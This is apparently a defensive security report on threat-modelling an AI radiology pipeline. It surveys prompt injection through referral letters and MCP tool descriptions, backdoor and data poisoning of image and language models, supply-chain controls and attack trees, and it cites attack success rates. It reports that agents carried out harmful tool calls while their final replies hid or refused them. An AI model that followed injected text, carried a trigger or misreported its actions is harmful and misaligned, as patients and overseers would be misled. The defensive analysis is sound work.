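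*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports higher success rates. The study simulated conversations between patients and three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model went through each of 12 clinical scenarios three times with an injection and three times without. The injected text promoted an unsafe treatment, sometimes with invented research to support it. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and 4 of 108 without one.

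Lee and colleagues then tested larger models on one scenario, in which the attack tried to make the model recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient. It succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But in all these tests the injection altered the user's own message, which a model is normally supposed to follow. This is more like an attack by someone inside the orchestrator than by someone who can only write a referral letter, so the rates may be too high for interface 6.

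*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) reports the test that most closely matches interface 6. Kearns attacked an application that writes medical reports from hospital records, using synthetic records and five models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Text placed in a record's free-text fields changed the reported Covid-19 result or its probability in 23 of 30 trials. Two of the attacks, worded as physicians' notes, worked on all five models. These are small, cheap models, most of the free-text attacks used a single patient encounter, and Kearns scored the results alone. Still, a hospital could easily choose a model of this size to draft thousands of reports.

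Larger and newer models seem to resist indirect prompt injection better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The scenarios covered several fields, and some involved healthcare tools. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team replayed 2,679 successful attacks on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

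These percentages are much lower than the medical ones partly because they count every failed attempt by people who were still experimenting. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who writes a referral letter can't see D's drafts, so they can't refine the wording by trial and error. But if D's host sells access to the same model, they can practise on it elsewhere. The competition also gave participants more information than a real attacker would usually have, such as the full conversation before the attack.

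In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with an automated attacker that refined its attacks before the final test. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit. Claude Code, the most resistant agent, failed about a quarter of its tests.

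None of these studies covers the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. Those models may well do better, but a hospital should test the exact version of D it plans to use on its own kinds of notes.

### When the model can act

In the CT pipeline, D can only write a draft. Its host might later turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. The agent can therefore change things outside the conversation, and every result it receives gives an attacker another place to hide an instruction.

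Suppose D can search the health record and manage follow-up appointments. The sentences in the referral letter could now lead D to cancel the patient's next CT. A radiologist can correct a wrong sentence before signing the report, but may never find out about the cancelled scan. An injected instruction could also make D search for another patient's details and copy them into the draft. Under the principle in FDA's discussion paper, D's tools would presumably be part of the device to evaluate.

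The agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. To succeed in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most attacks had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused. The hospital therefore needs a record of tool calls from the software that runs them.

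### Tool connectors and messages between agents

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). A hospital might run one MCP server for the health record and another for appointments. When the agent's software connects to a server, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's description and inputs.

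The tool's description is ordinary text with no limit on length or content. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three pieces of server text that go into the model's input word for word, without the agent framework validating them. The tool's description can affect which tool the model chooses, the description of its inputs can affect what the model asks for, and the tool's response can affect what the model does next. A vendor, or someone who has broken into a vendor's server, could therefore redirect D by editing a description, without changing D or any patient's notes.

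In the threat model, tool descriptions belong with the software updates on interface 8. The hospital can keep a copy of each approved description and block the tool if the text changes. This creates work even when a vendor only corrects a typo, and it doesn't detect a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. The extra work still seems worthwhile, because Chen and colleagues found that attacks through tools succeeded more often than attacks through outside content such as emails.

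MCP servers also hold credentials. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that the server uses its own access to databases and other systems to carry out the agent's requests, so those systems receive the operations only from the server. In the CT pipeline, the health record might log a search under the connector's account both when the radiologist asked for it and when a sentence in a letter caused it. The connector should therefore pass on the identity of the user and the current patient, and the health record should check both.

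Some designs divide D's work between several agents. One might summarise the earlier notes and another write the report. The second agent then receives the attacker's claim in the first agent's summary, without the letterhead that showed it came from an outside clinic. Each statement in the summary should therefore keep a link to its source. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* showed that a log of messages between agents can attribute a result to the wrong agent unless the system verifies each agent's identity.

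### Filtering text and limiting access

The simplest defence is to label the notes as untrusted material and tell D not to follow instructions in them. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, labelling and cleaning retrieved documents stopped most attacks but not all of them, so a patient's safety shouldn't depend on it. Clusmann and colleagues found that adding ethical instructions reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. Using a second copy of the model as a supervisor didn't solve the problem either.

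Filters that search for suspicious text have a similar weakness. The filter in Kearns' redesigned application compared incoming text with 55 known injection phrases, among other checks. It rejected only 2 of the 20 attacks on free-text fields, both crude commands to override earlier instructions. The attacks worded as physicians' notes passed because they looked like the material the application was meant to process.

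A stricter approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a design that Kearns describes, derives the agent's steps from the user's request alone. Text the agent retrieves later can fill in values but can't add steps, and the system tracks where each value is allowed to go. On a general test of agents, CaMeL completed most tasks with provable security, though it made the agents somewhat less useful. It could stop a letter from making D cancel a scan. It would be less help against a false sentence in the report, because D's job is to write sentences based on the notes.

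The hospital can also withhold the free text and give D only coded facts that its own staff entered, such as the date and size of an earlier nodule. This removes most of the attack surface at interface 6, but D may then miss something important that appears only in a letter, such as a cancer treated abroad. A compromise is to show outside letters to the radiologist and keep them out of D's input.

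A fixed output format also limits the damage. If D has to choose a follow-up interval from a list and can't include links or images, an attacker can't use the draft to send data to an outside website, but can still make D choose the wrong interval.

Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs for its task. Kearns tested it as part of a broader redesign. In the original application, one agent had every tool and shared a conversation across requests. The redesign split the work between agents with separate data and tools, moved prompt assembly to the server, and blocked any tool call that wasn't on an agent's approved list.

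| Attacker's goal | Successes before redesign | Successes after redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report's content | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

None of the three remaining disclosures included a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still issued the harmful call, but the approved list blocked it. This is good evidence for enforcing permissions in ordinary software, outside the model.

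Least privilege did almost nothing to protect the diagnosis from text in the clinical fields, because a model that writes reports can write a false one without extra access. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results, so the smaller differences in the table deserve caution. But the difference between the first row and the tool attacks is large and consistent with how the controls work.

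### Checks that don't depend on the model

Kearns proposes that clinical values should bypass the language model, though the study didn't test this. In the CT pipeline, the orchestrator could copy B's diameter and C's score directly into a protected part of the report after D finishes writing, so that D could neither change nor omit them. Software could then compare D's sentences with those values and flag a draft that gives a different number or leaves out a nodule.

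This check would catch the crudest versions of the attack in the referral letter. It would be less likely to catch a draft that gives the right score but says no follow-up is needed. A rule could link each range of scores to the usual follow-up, but a doctor may have good reasons to choose a different one, for example if the patient is already being treated for advanced cancer. The software should therefore show the disagreement to the radiologist and let them decide. The check also assumes that the orchestrator has not been compromised, because an attacker who controls it could change both the score and the comparison.

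*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a more formal version of such checks. The software that handles a model's output also produces a mathematical proof that the output meets a stated rule. A small program called a proof checker verifies the proof, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the software that produced it. The proofs use Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

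For the CT pipeline, a certificate could prove that the score in the report equals the score in C's message, or that the report mentions every nodule on B's list. It could also show that a request to book a scan met certain conditions, such as naming the right patient. It could not prove that the nodule is benign. Koomullil acknowledges this limit, distinguishing proof that a computation followed its specification from proof that a diagnosis is correct.

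Some of the certificates also depend on the judgement of other models. In Koomullil's example, a system reports 95% support for a drug recommendation, even though the drug's official label contradicts one of the recommendation's claims, that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. A certificate can block the recommendation if the contradictions exceed a set limit. But a language model first has to break the recommendation into claims and judge whether the label contradicts each one, and the proof is only as reliable as those judgements. If the source documents are false, the certificate may still confirm that the answer agrees with them, as it might with the referral letter.

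The results so far are promising but come from outside medicine. On a public set of general-knowledge questions, the method caught every contradiction that Koomullil inserted but also blocked 6.4% of sound answers. In a test of agents working with computer files, it blocked 67% of unsafe actions, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden commands. It blocked no harmless actions. The rules didn't cover the remaining unsafe actions, and a valid proof doesn't protect against actions that the rules leave out.

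For a single hospital, simply comparing two numbers probably gives most of the benefit at much lower cost. Certificates make more sense where the companies don't trust each other's software. D's host could attach a certificate to each draft, and the hospital could check the certificate without seeing how D works.

### The case for and against relying on the radiologist

Unlike the software checks, the radiologist at interface 7 can look at the scan and decide what it shows. Text hidden in a letter doesn't alter the scan or influence a radiologist who never reads it. In the example, a 14-millimetre nodule is plainly visible, and a draft that calls it harmless contradicts the image. The radiologist may also know that no specialist at the hospital reviewed the patient.

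Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions and take responsibility for them. Goh, Liu and colleagues (*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, 2026) similarly argue that a clinician should approve high-impact actions. Their example is an assistant that prepares changes to a patient's medication but can't update the medication list until a clinician agrees. Such approval is a strong safeguard for tools because it comes before the action.

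The main objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The suggestions were categories, not drafted reports, so the size of the effect at interface 7 is uncertain. But the experiment gives little reason to think experience alone solves the problem.

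Attackers can also choose errors that are hard to see. A radiologist can measure a nodule but can't tell by eye whether C's score was 6% or 16%. As Kearns notes, an altered report looks like a normal one. Hospitals adopt drafting software largely to save time, but checking every statement against its source might take a radiologist as long as writing the report unaided.

The radiologist therefore provides more protection if they form an opinion before reading the draft. The viewer could hold back D's text until the radiologist has looked at the scan and recorded the main findings. This keeps their judgement independent but loses some of the time the draft saves. A quicker option is to show B's measurements and C's score beside the draft, taken directly from those models, and to mark any sentence that relies on an outside letter. Radiologists would then know where to look, although they may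 stop noticing the marks if most reports have several.

The hospital can measure how well this works by giving its radiologists old scans with drafts, some of which contain deliberate errors, and counting how many errors they correct at their normal reading speed. It should count wrong measurements, omitted nodules and unjustified reassurance separately, because a radiologist who reliably catches wrong measurements may still miss unjustified reassurance.

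## What can be compromised before the pipeline runs?

An attacker can use interface 8 to change a model before the hospital installs it, without altering a patient's scan or notes. The model's false results then look like normal output.

### The supply path of one model

Model B's maker probably started from a base model like those described earlier and fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further, on labelled chest CTs. Training produces the weights, the millions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an image. The maker packs the weights and the software they need into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable server, and publishes it on an update server, where the hospital's machine downloads it.

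| Step | Who controls it | What a compromise would change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hospitals and public collections that supply scans, and the people who label them | What B learns to call a nodule |
| Pretrained base model | An outside laboratory or company, or whoever uploaded the copy that B's maker downloaded | Potentially every model built on it |
| Fine-tuning | B's maker, or a contractor | B's answers, in general or only for chosen scans |
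| Stored weights | B's maker and its storage provider | B's answers, with no need to interfere in training |
| Container | B's maker, and the authors of the libraries inside it | How the software prepares images and reports results, and possibly who controls the server |
| Update server | B's maker, or a hosting company | Which version every customer installs |
| Running system | The hospital, and support engineers with remote access | Results at one hospital |

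An early compromise can reach many hospitals, but the attacker can't be sure that it will survive later training. At the last step, they can make exactly the change they want, but only in one place. The stored weights and the update server are probably the most valuable targets because an attacker can make a precise change there and still reach many hospitals.

Some of these attacks require no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who can edit the container could change the image-resizing code so that every nodule comes out slightly smaller. B's weights would stay the same, so a check on the weights alone would miss the change.

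### How hidden triggers work

In data poisoning, the attacker alters a model's training data. The attacker may want to make the model worse for everyone or for one group of patients. A more selective attack plants a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The attacker adds training scans that contain a faint pattern and labels them nodule-free. B learns its real task from the other scans, but also learns to treat any scan with the pattern as nodule-free. Months later, the attacker puts the pattern into one patient's CT and B reports no nodule.

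That attack requires one weakness in the supply of training data and another at interface 1. But a trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, such as one common in a particular group of patients, and then the attacker never needs access to a scan.

Ordinary accuracy tests use clean scans, which do not contain the attacker's pattern, so B scores about as well as a sound model would. Testing on more clean scans would not expose the trigger. Poisoning aimed at a group of patients may also not show up in the overall average. Suppose B normally finds 95% of nodules, and poisoning cuts this to 50% for a group that accounts for 2% of nodules. In a test on 1,000 nodules, the overall rate would fall to 94.1%, a drop within the margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Counting the group's 20 nodules separately would reveal the problem, since B would find about 10 instead of 19, but testers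 would first have to think of checking that group.

An attacker may need to poison only a small number of training documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on text that included documents designed to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share, so adding clean data offers less protection than one might expect.

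Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, but the team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They didn't test whether triggers planted early still work after the safety training that commercial models later receive. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger.

A more sophisticated attacker can plan for that training. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in image models, then trained the models to ignore it before release. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data made the trigger work again. In one test, they fine-tuned such a model, as a victim would, on tissue slides from three hospitals and used it on slides from a fourth. The model classified 88% of clean images correctly. Adding the trigger changed its answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 72%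 of the tumour images (±12 percentage points).

Testing the base model as delivered would miss this attack. Of the seven defences that Jin and colleagues tried, six either couldn't reliably remove the trigger without making the model much less accurate, or failed after more fine-tuning. The seventh worked on only one family of models. However, the attacker had to anticipate the victim's task and collect similar images, so the method can't sabotage every use of a base model.

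The compromised part can also be very small. Some developers leave a medical base model unchanged and adapt it with a learned prompt, a short set of numbers added to its text input. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a contractor or a public repository could supply a prompt with a hidden trigger. The base model's file would still be genuine. The paper's repair method learns a replacement prompt from a small set of clean images, and it reduced the attack's success more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did.

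### Poisoned medical language models

For a language model such as D, the poison can be ordinary-looking text on the web. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted false medical information into the Pile, a popular collection of training text, including an invented article on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to NYU Langone, whose researchers did the work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The standard open-source benchmarks for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, also emphasises how little misinformation was needed.

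The team's proposed defence compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which would determine whether a busy hospital could use the defence. An attacker could also target the graph itself. Developers often build such graphs from published papers, and in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could exploit this with machine-written text.

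Later work by Souly and colleagues suggests that a percentage such as 0.001% may be the wrong measure of an attacker's effort, because the number of poisoned documents matters more. It is unclear whether this also applies to false medical facts because, unlike a made-up trigger phrase, they have to compete with true statements elsewhere in the training text.

An attacker also has to get the text into the training set. Earlier studies often used Wikipedia, but in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined public comment sections. They estimated how much injected text survives web crawling and filtering, and concluded that comments are a possible route.

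Fine-tuning is more exposed because its data sets are smaller and often come from fewer people. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025) found both open-source and proprietary models vulnerable to manipulation in prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Defences help only partly. In a test on three small medical text classifiers, *SCOUT* (2025) reduced one attack's success rate from at least 94.6% to between 24.7% and 44.2%.

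### Measurements and estimates in the JMIR analysis

The broadest review of the subject is Abtahi's *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, January 2026). It draws on 41 security studies and constructs eight hypothetical attacks. Some of its claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
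| 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model, typically with at least 60% success | Other teams' laboratory measurements, largely on non-medical data |
| The number of samples matters, not their share | Experiments on language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and older work on image classifiers |
| Detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years | Expert judgement |
| One poisoned base model could affect 50 to 200 institutions | A hypothetical scenario, by analogy with an attack on ordinary software |
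| Comparing several different models would expose poisoning | A proposal that nobody has validated in clinical use |

Abtahi rates confidence as medium for five of the scenarios, low for three and high for none. A high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. None of the scenarios describes a documented incident. Abtahi is less careful in the summary of findings, which lists the detection times alongside the empirical results.

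*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* reports that five documented network intrusion campaigns lasted 517 days on average. This makes a delay of a year plausible for a poisoned clinical model, but the evidence is indirect because not all of the campaigns were specific to healthcare and none was a test of poisoned models.

In the JMIR paper, Abtahi also argues that finding a poisoning campaign may require comparing records across many patients, which hospitals often avoid for fear of breaking privacy law. Abtahi accepts that US and European law can permit such analysis for security, so the obstacle is largely procedure and caution.

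### Shared parts and feedback between models

Chaining models gives an attacker some opportunities that a single model doesn't, for example when several components are built on the same base model. As described earlier, models with a common base tend to fail on the same scans by accident, and an attacker could cause such failures deliberately by hiding a trigger in the base. If B and a second detector bought to check it both came from the same poisoned base, one trigger pattern might cause the same error in both, and the hospital would see the two models agree.

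This wouldn't always work, because the attack by Jin and colleagues depends on anticipating the task. A trigger prepared for nodule detection might not affect A's choice of series. Khan and colleagues tested whether triggered prompts still worked when moved to other medical models. Some did, but the effect depended on the direction of the move and on the data set. A hospital that trains its own model has the same exposure if it starts from a public base model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often do this, partly because training from scratch takes so much computing.

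A shared library is a simpler target. If the orchestrator, A and B all use the same toolkit to open DICOM files, one tampered release could give an attacker control of all three.

One model's output can also become another's training data. Radiologists' outlines are expensive, so the maker of C might train its next version on outlines from B. If an attacker has made B draw certain nodules too small, C learns to treat those outlines as normal. Replacing B with a sound version would not remove the error from C or from any stored labels.

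One of the JMIR scenarios applies this idea to an AI scribe, a language model that writes up consultations. The attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. The scribe records the symptoms accurately, and the health system later trains its clinical models on the notes. If the scribe also trains on its own notes, the false pattern can reinforce itself. Abtahi gives this scenario a low confidence rating, and it would be hard to keep hundreds of paid participants quiet. But D's host could create a similar loop without fake patients by training D on reports that radiologists signed after only light editing. Marking machine-written text in the record would let developers exclude it, though a heavily corrected draft is hard to classify.

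The third opportunity is the reference store, a collection of guidelines or past cases that D searches while it drafts. An attacker who plants a false guideline there doesn't need to influence any training. The text can take effect at the next search, while D's weights and container remain genuine. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, in which each poisoned passage or chain of reasoning promotes a particular wrong answer to a medical question. It measures whether a defence corrects wrong answers and whether it spoils right ones.

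A reference store is easier to repair than a model, because the hospital can delete a false document, whereas removing something a model has learned may require retraining. The hospital can treat each change to the store like a software update, with a version number and a named person who approves it.

### Controls along the supply path

Provenance records document where training data and base models came from, who changed them and when. They can't show that the data is true. They are most useful after someone discovers a poisoned collection, when B's maker needs to know which of its products used it.

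Signing a model's weights lets the hospital detect changes made after signing. The maker signs the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and the hospital's server checks the signature before it loads the model. This stops an attacker who controls the update server but not the signing key. It doesn't stop poisoning that happened before signing, or an attacker inside the maker's build system, who can obtain a genuine signature. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders used a software company's build process to reach thousands of organisations. The signature also needs to cover the rest of the container and any small additions to the model, such as a learned prompt.

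Models C and D run elsewhere, so the hospital never receives a file to check. It could send C the same test cases every day and compare the scores. That would reveal many unannounced replacements of the model, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test cases.

Some common model file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. An attacker could therefore use a downloaded model to take over the server before it analyses any scans. Formats such as safetensors store only the model's numerical weights and a description of how to arrange them. Switching to one of these formats usually takes little work and prevents this attack, but the weights themselves could still be poisoned.

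A sealed test set, made up of scans the supplier has never seen, prevents anyone from tuning a model to pass the test. Comparing a model's old and new versions scan by scan is more informative than comparing their average scores, because it shows which patients would get a different result. Sealed tests still can't include a trigger that nobody knows about. They also become less useful over time, because every result the hospital reports to the supplier reveals something about the scans.

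In a staged release, the new version goes to a few hospitals first, or runs beside the old one without affecting patients. This can catch crashes and general loss of accuracy, including problems caused by an update that nobody has tampered with. It is unlikely to catch a trigger that an attacker plans to use on one patient next year. Delay is also risky if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so urgent security fixes may need a shorter trial.

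Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, helps when a new release goes wrong, but only if the earlier version was sound. If an intruder has been inside the maker's network for 517 days, last month's version may also be compromised. The maker therefore needs to keep older versions and their records for well over a year. Rollback can also help an attacker, who could offer the hospital an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. The server should refuse older versions unless an authorised person approves the change. The maker can record this rule in the updatability view, one of the architecture views that FDA recommends.

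Signing and safe formats seem the best places to start, because they require few resources and work reliably against specific attacks. Poisoning that occurs before signing is harder to address because no available test can rule it out. The hospital therefore also has to rely on checks elsewhere in the pipeline, such as a radiologist who looks at the scan before reading the draft.

### What a bill of materials records about a model

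A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's software components, with their suppliers and versions. If someone finds a flaw in a DICOM toolkit, a hospital with good SBOMs can quickly search for every product that contains the toolkit.

General SBOM rules don't fit models well. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with international partners in July, adds a hash for each component and a signature from the SBOM's author. It also calls for a new SBOM with every version. But it adds nothing specific to AI and lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A supplier could read that as permission to omit the weights, the part of B that matters most. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that current SBOM standards don't fully capture models and data sets. An AI bill of materials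 (AIBOM) extends the SBOM to cover them.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. A hospital could use it to answer many questions about B, but not to determine whether B is sound.

| Question about B | Relevant entry | What the entry can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the maker released? | Hash of the weights | Whether the file was sound at release |
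| What did the maker build it from? | Lineage, including the base model | Whether the base model has a hidden trigger |
| Where did the training data come from? | Origin, collection, labelling and hash of each data set | Whether someone poisoned the data before the maker computed the hash |
| How does data move between components? | System data flow | Whether each receiver checks what arrives |
| How well does it resist attack? | Security controls and robustness measurements | How it performs against an attack nobody tested |

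The author of a software bill of materials (SBOM) who lacks access to a model's file can enter the file's hash as unknown. This could be common at companies that build on a model they only reach over the internet. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools mainly look for known flaws in code, so they would help less with a poisoned data set unless someone had identified and reported it. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops.

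A complete list can also be false. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a tool that generates AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing platform, and scores each AIBOM out of 100 for how much of the expected information it contains. A poisoned model with carefully written documentation could therefore score higher than a sound model with sparse documentation.

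For the CT pipeline, the hospital would need to combine the three suppliers' lists with one for its own orchestrator. Comparing the lists could show that two models share a base model or library, if the suppliers disclose it and identify it the same way.

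## How are separate weaknesses combined, ranked and tested?

The 84 STRIDE questions produce a long list of threats to the chest CT pipeline, but the list doesn't show which threats could together cause a missed cancer. In their playbook, MITRE and MDIC note that such checklists make it hard to see how threats connect, and that a threat can look urgent even though a control elsewhere already stops it. One remedy is to start from the harm and work backwards to the threats that could cause it.

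### Building an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram with a harm at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces the idea to the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991, which closely resemble the fault trees that safety engineers draw. In *Attack Trees* (1999), Schneier argued that "security" means little without specifying who the attacker is and how long the protection has to last.

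For each event, the team asks what would have to happen just before it, and repeats the question until it reaches something an attacker could do. In the CT pipeline, the harm at the top might be "the report leaves out a cancer", and three branches could lead to it. The effort scores are invented, and a higher score means more work for the attacker.

- **Mislead D with a letter (5).** The attacker gets a false statement about the nodule into the health record, as in the referral letter described earlier.
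- **Alter B's result.** The attacker gets onto the hospital network with a stolen password (3), then takes over the orchestrator and deletes the nodule from B's message (4).
- **Erase the nodule from the scan.** The attacker uses the same stolen password (3), then edits every affected slice in the archive convincingly (6).

If any one of several events is enough, the team takes the lowest score, because the attacker can choose the easiest event. If the attacker needs all of them, the team adds the scores. The letter scores 5, the altered message scores 3 + 4 = 7, and the erased nodule scores 3 + 6 = 9.

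| Defence | Letter | Altered message | Erased nodule | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Keep outside letters away from D | Closed | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Stronger logins (3 becomes 8) | 5 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | Closed | 12 | 14 | 12 |

Closing the letter path, the easiest of the three, raises the minimum only from 5 to 7. Stronger logins make the other two paths much harder, but alone they leave the minimum at 5 because the letter path is still open. A team that judged each defence separately might reject stronger logins, although the two defences together raise the minimum to 12.

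The scores depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on securing servers, points out that cost estimates can change completely with the type of attacker, and recommends modelling as many types as the team realistically needs. For a member of the hospital's IT staff who already has a login, the first step would score 0, so altering B's message would score only 4 in total. Neither defence in the table would raise that total. Adding scores is also crude, because it assumes that they all measure the same thing, such as days of work.

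The tree must also include the radiologist. The signed report will omit the cancer only if the radiologist also fails to add it, and no amount of effort lets the attacker guarantee that. Only the attack in the third branch also hides the nodule from the radiologist, so a determined attacker might prefer it even though it takes the most effort.

MITRE and MDIC recommend drawing at least one path across every trust boundary. As with STRIDE, they suggest including paths that existing controls should block. Drawing a separate tree for each boundary and linking the trees helps the team consider attackers who start partway along a path, such as a support engineer who already has access to the server for A and B.

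An attack tree contains only what its builders thought of, and building a useful one takes considerable expertise. MITRE and MDIC therefore suggest that beginners start with STRIDE. The team can later check whether each STRIDE threat appears somewhere in the tree.

### Exploitability instead of probability

Safety engineers usually rank a risk by how severe and how probable the harm is. This approach, used in ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, works well for a part that fails at a measurable rate. Attacks have no such rate, because an attacker may ignore a weakness for years and then use it every day.

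FDA says in its 2026 guidance that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, which is how readily someone could use a weakness. MITRE and MDIC give similar advice about attack trees because they know of no effective way to calculate the probability of attacks by people.

Suppose B crashes on a combination of image labels that occurs in one scan in 50,000. A safety team might accept a fault that rare, but an attacker who knows the combination can put it in every scan. FDA asks manufacturers to consider this possibility when they assess known faults.

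In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, FDA suggests rating exploitability with a scheme such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS factors include whether the attacker needs physical access, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take some action. The manufacturer then compares exploitability with the severity of patient harm to decide whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled.

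FDA illustrates this with two devices that each have an unused communication port open. On one, a design feature blocks remote installation of unauthorised software. An attacker would need physical access, so the manufacturer judges the risk controlled. The other has no such protection, so its risk is uncontrolled, even though nobody has reported a serious injury or death.

CVSS rates individual software flaws, so it can underrate a path that combines several. The altered-message path depends on a stolen password and on C not checking the message, and it might be that neither weakness would score highly alone. The letter path may involve no conventional software flaw. The team should rate the whole path and use CVSS only for the steps it fits.

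One objection to ranking by exploitability is that it ignores motive. Hospitals have limited budgets, and an easy attack that benefits nobody may deserve less money than a harder one that criminals already use. Records of past attacks can help hospitals set these priorities, but they don't justify assigning a precise probability to an attack.

The rating also has to account for future risk, because FDA expects a weakness to become easier to exploit as a device ages. Before a product reaches the market, FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating. It also recommends designing out any flaw listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

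### Carrying a result into the safety file

FDA recommends separate assessments for safety and security, and asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. Two documents from AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, cover how the two are connected. TIR57 describes a security risk process linked in both directions to the safety process. SW96 sets specific requirements for managing security risk throughout a product's life, using the framework of ISO 14971.

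For the altered measurement at interface 4, the transfer could work like this:

1. The security file records the path, its exploitability and the existing controls.
2. The safety file records the consequence. The radiologist receives a draft that describes a 14-millimetre nodule as 4 millimetres, and the patient's cancer diagnosis comes late. On the five-level scale in FDA's 2016 guidance, which runs from negligible to catastrophic, the worst outcome is catastrophic because the patient could die.
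3. The safety team needs a probability. The 2016 guidance accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or a default value of one. The team could set the probability of the attack to one and separately estimate how often a radiologist would sign the false draft.
4. Any new control goes back to the security team, which checks whether it creates another weakness.

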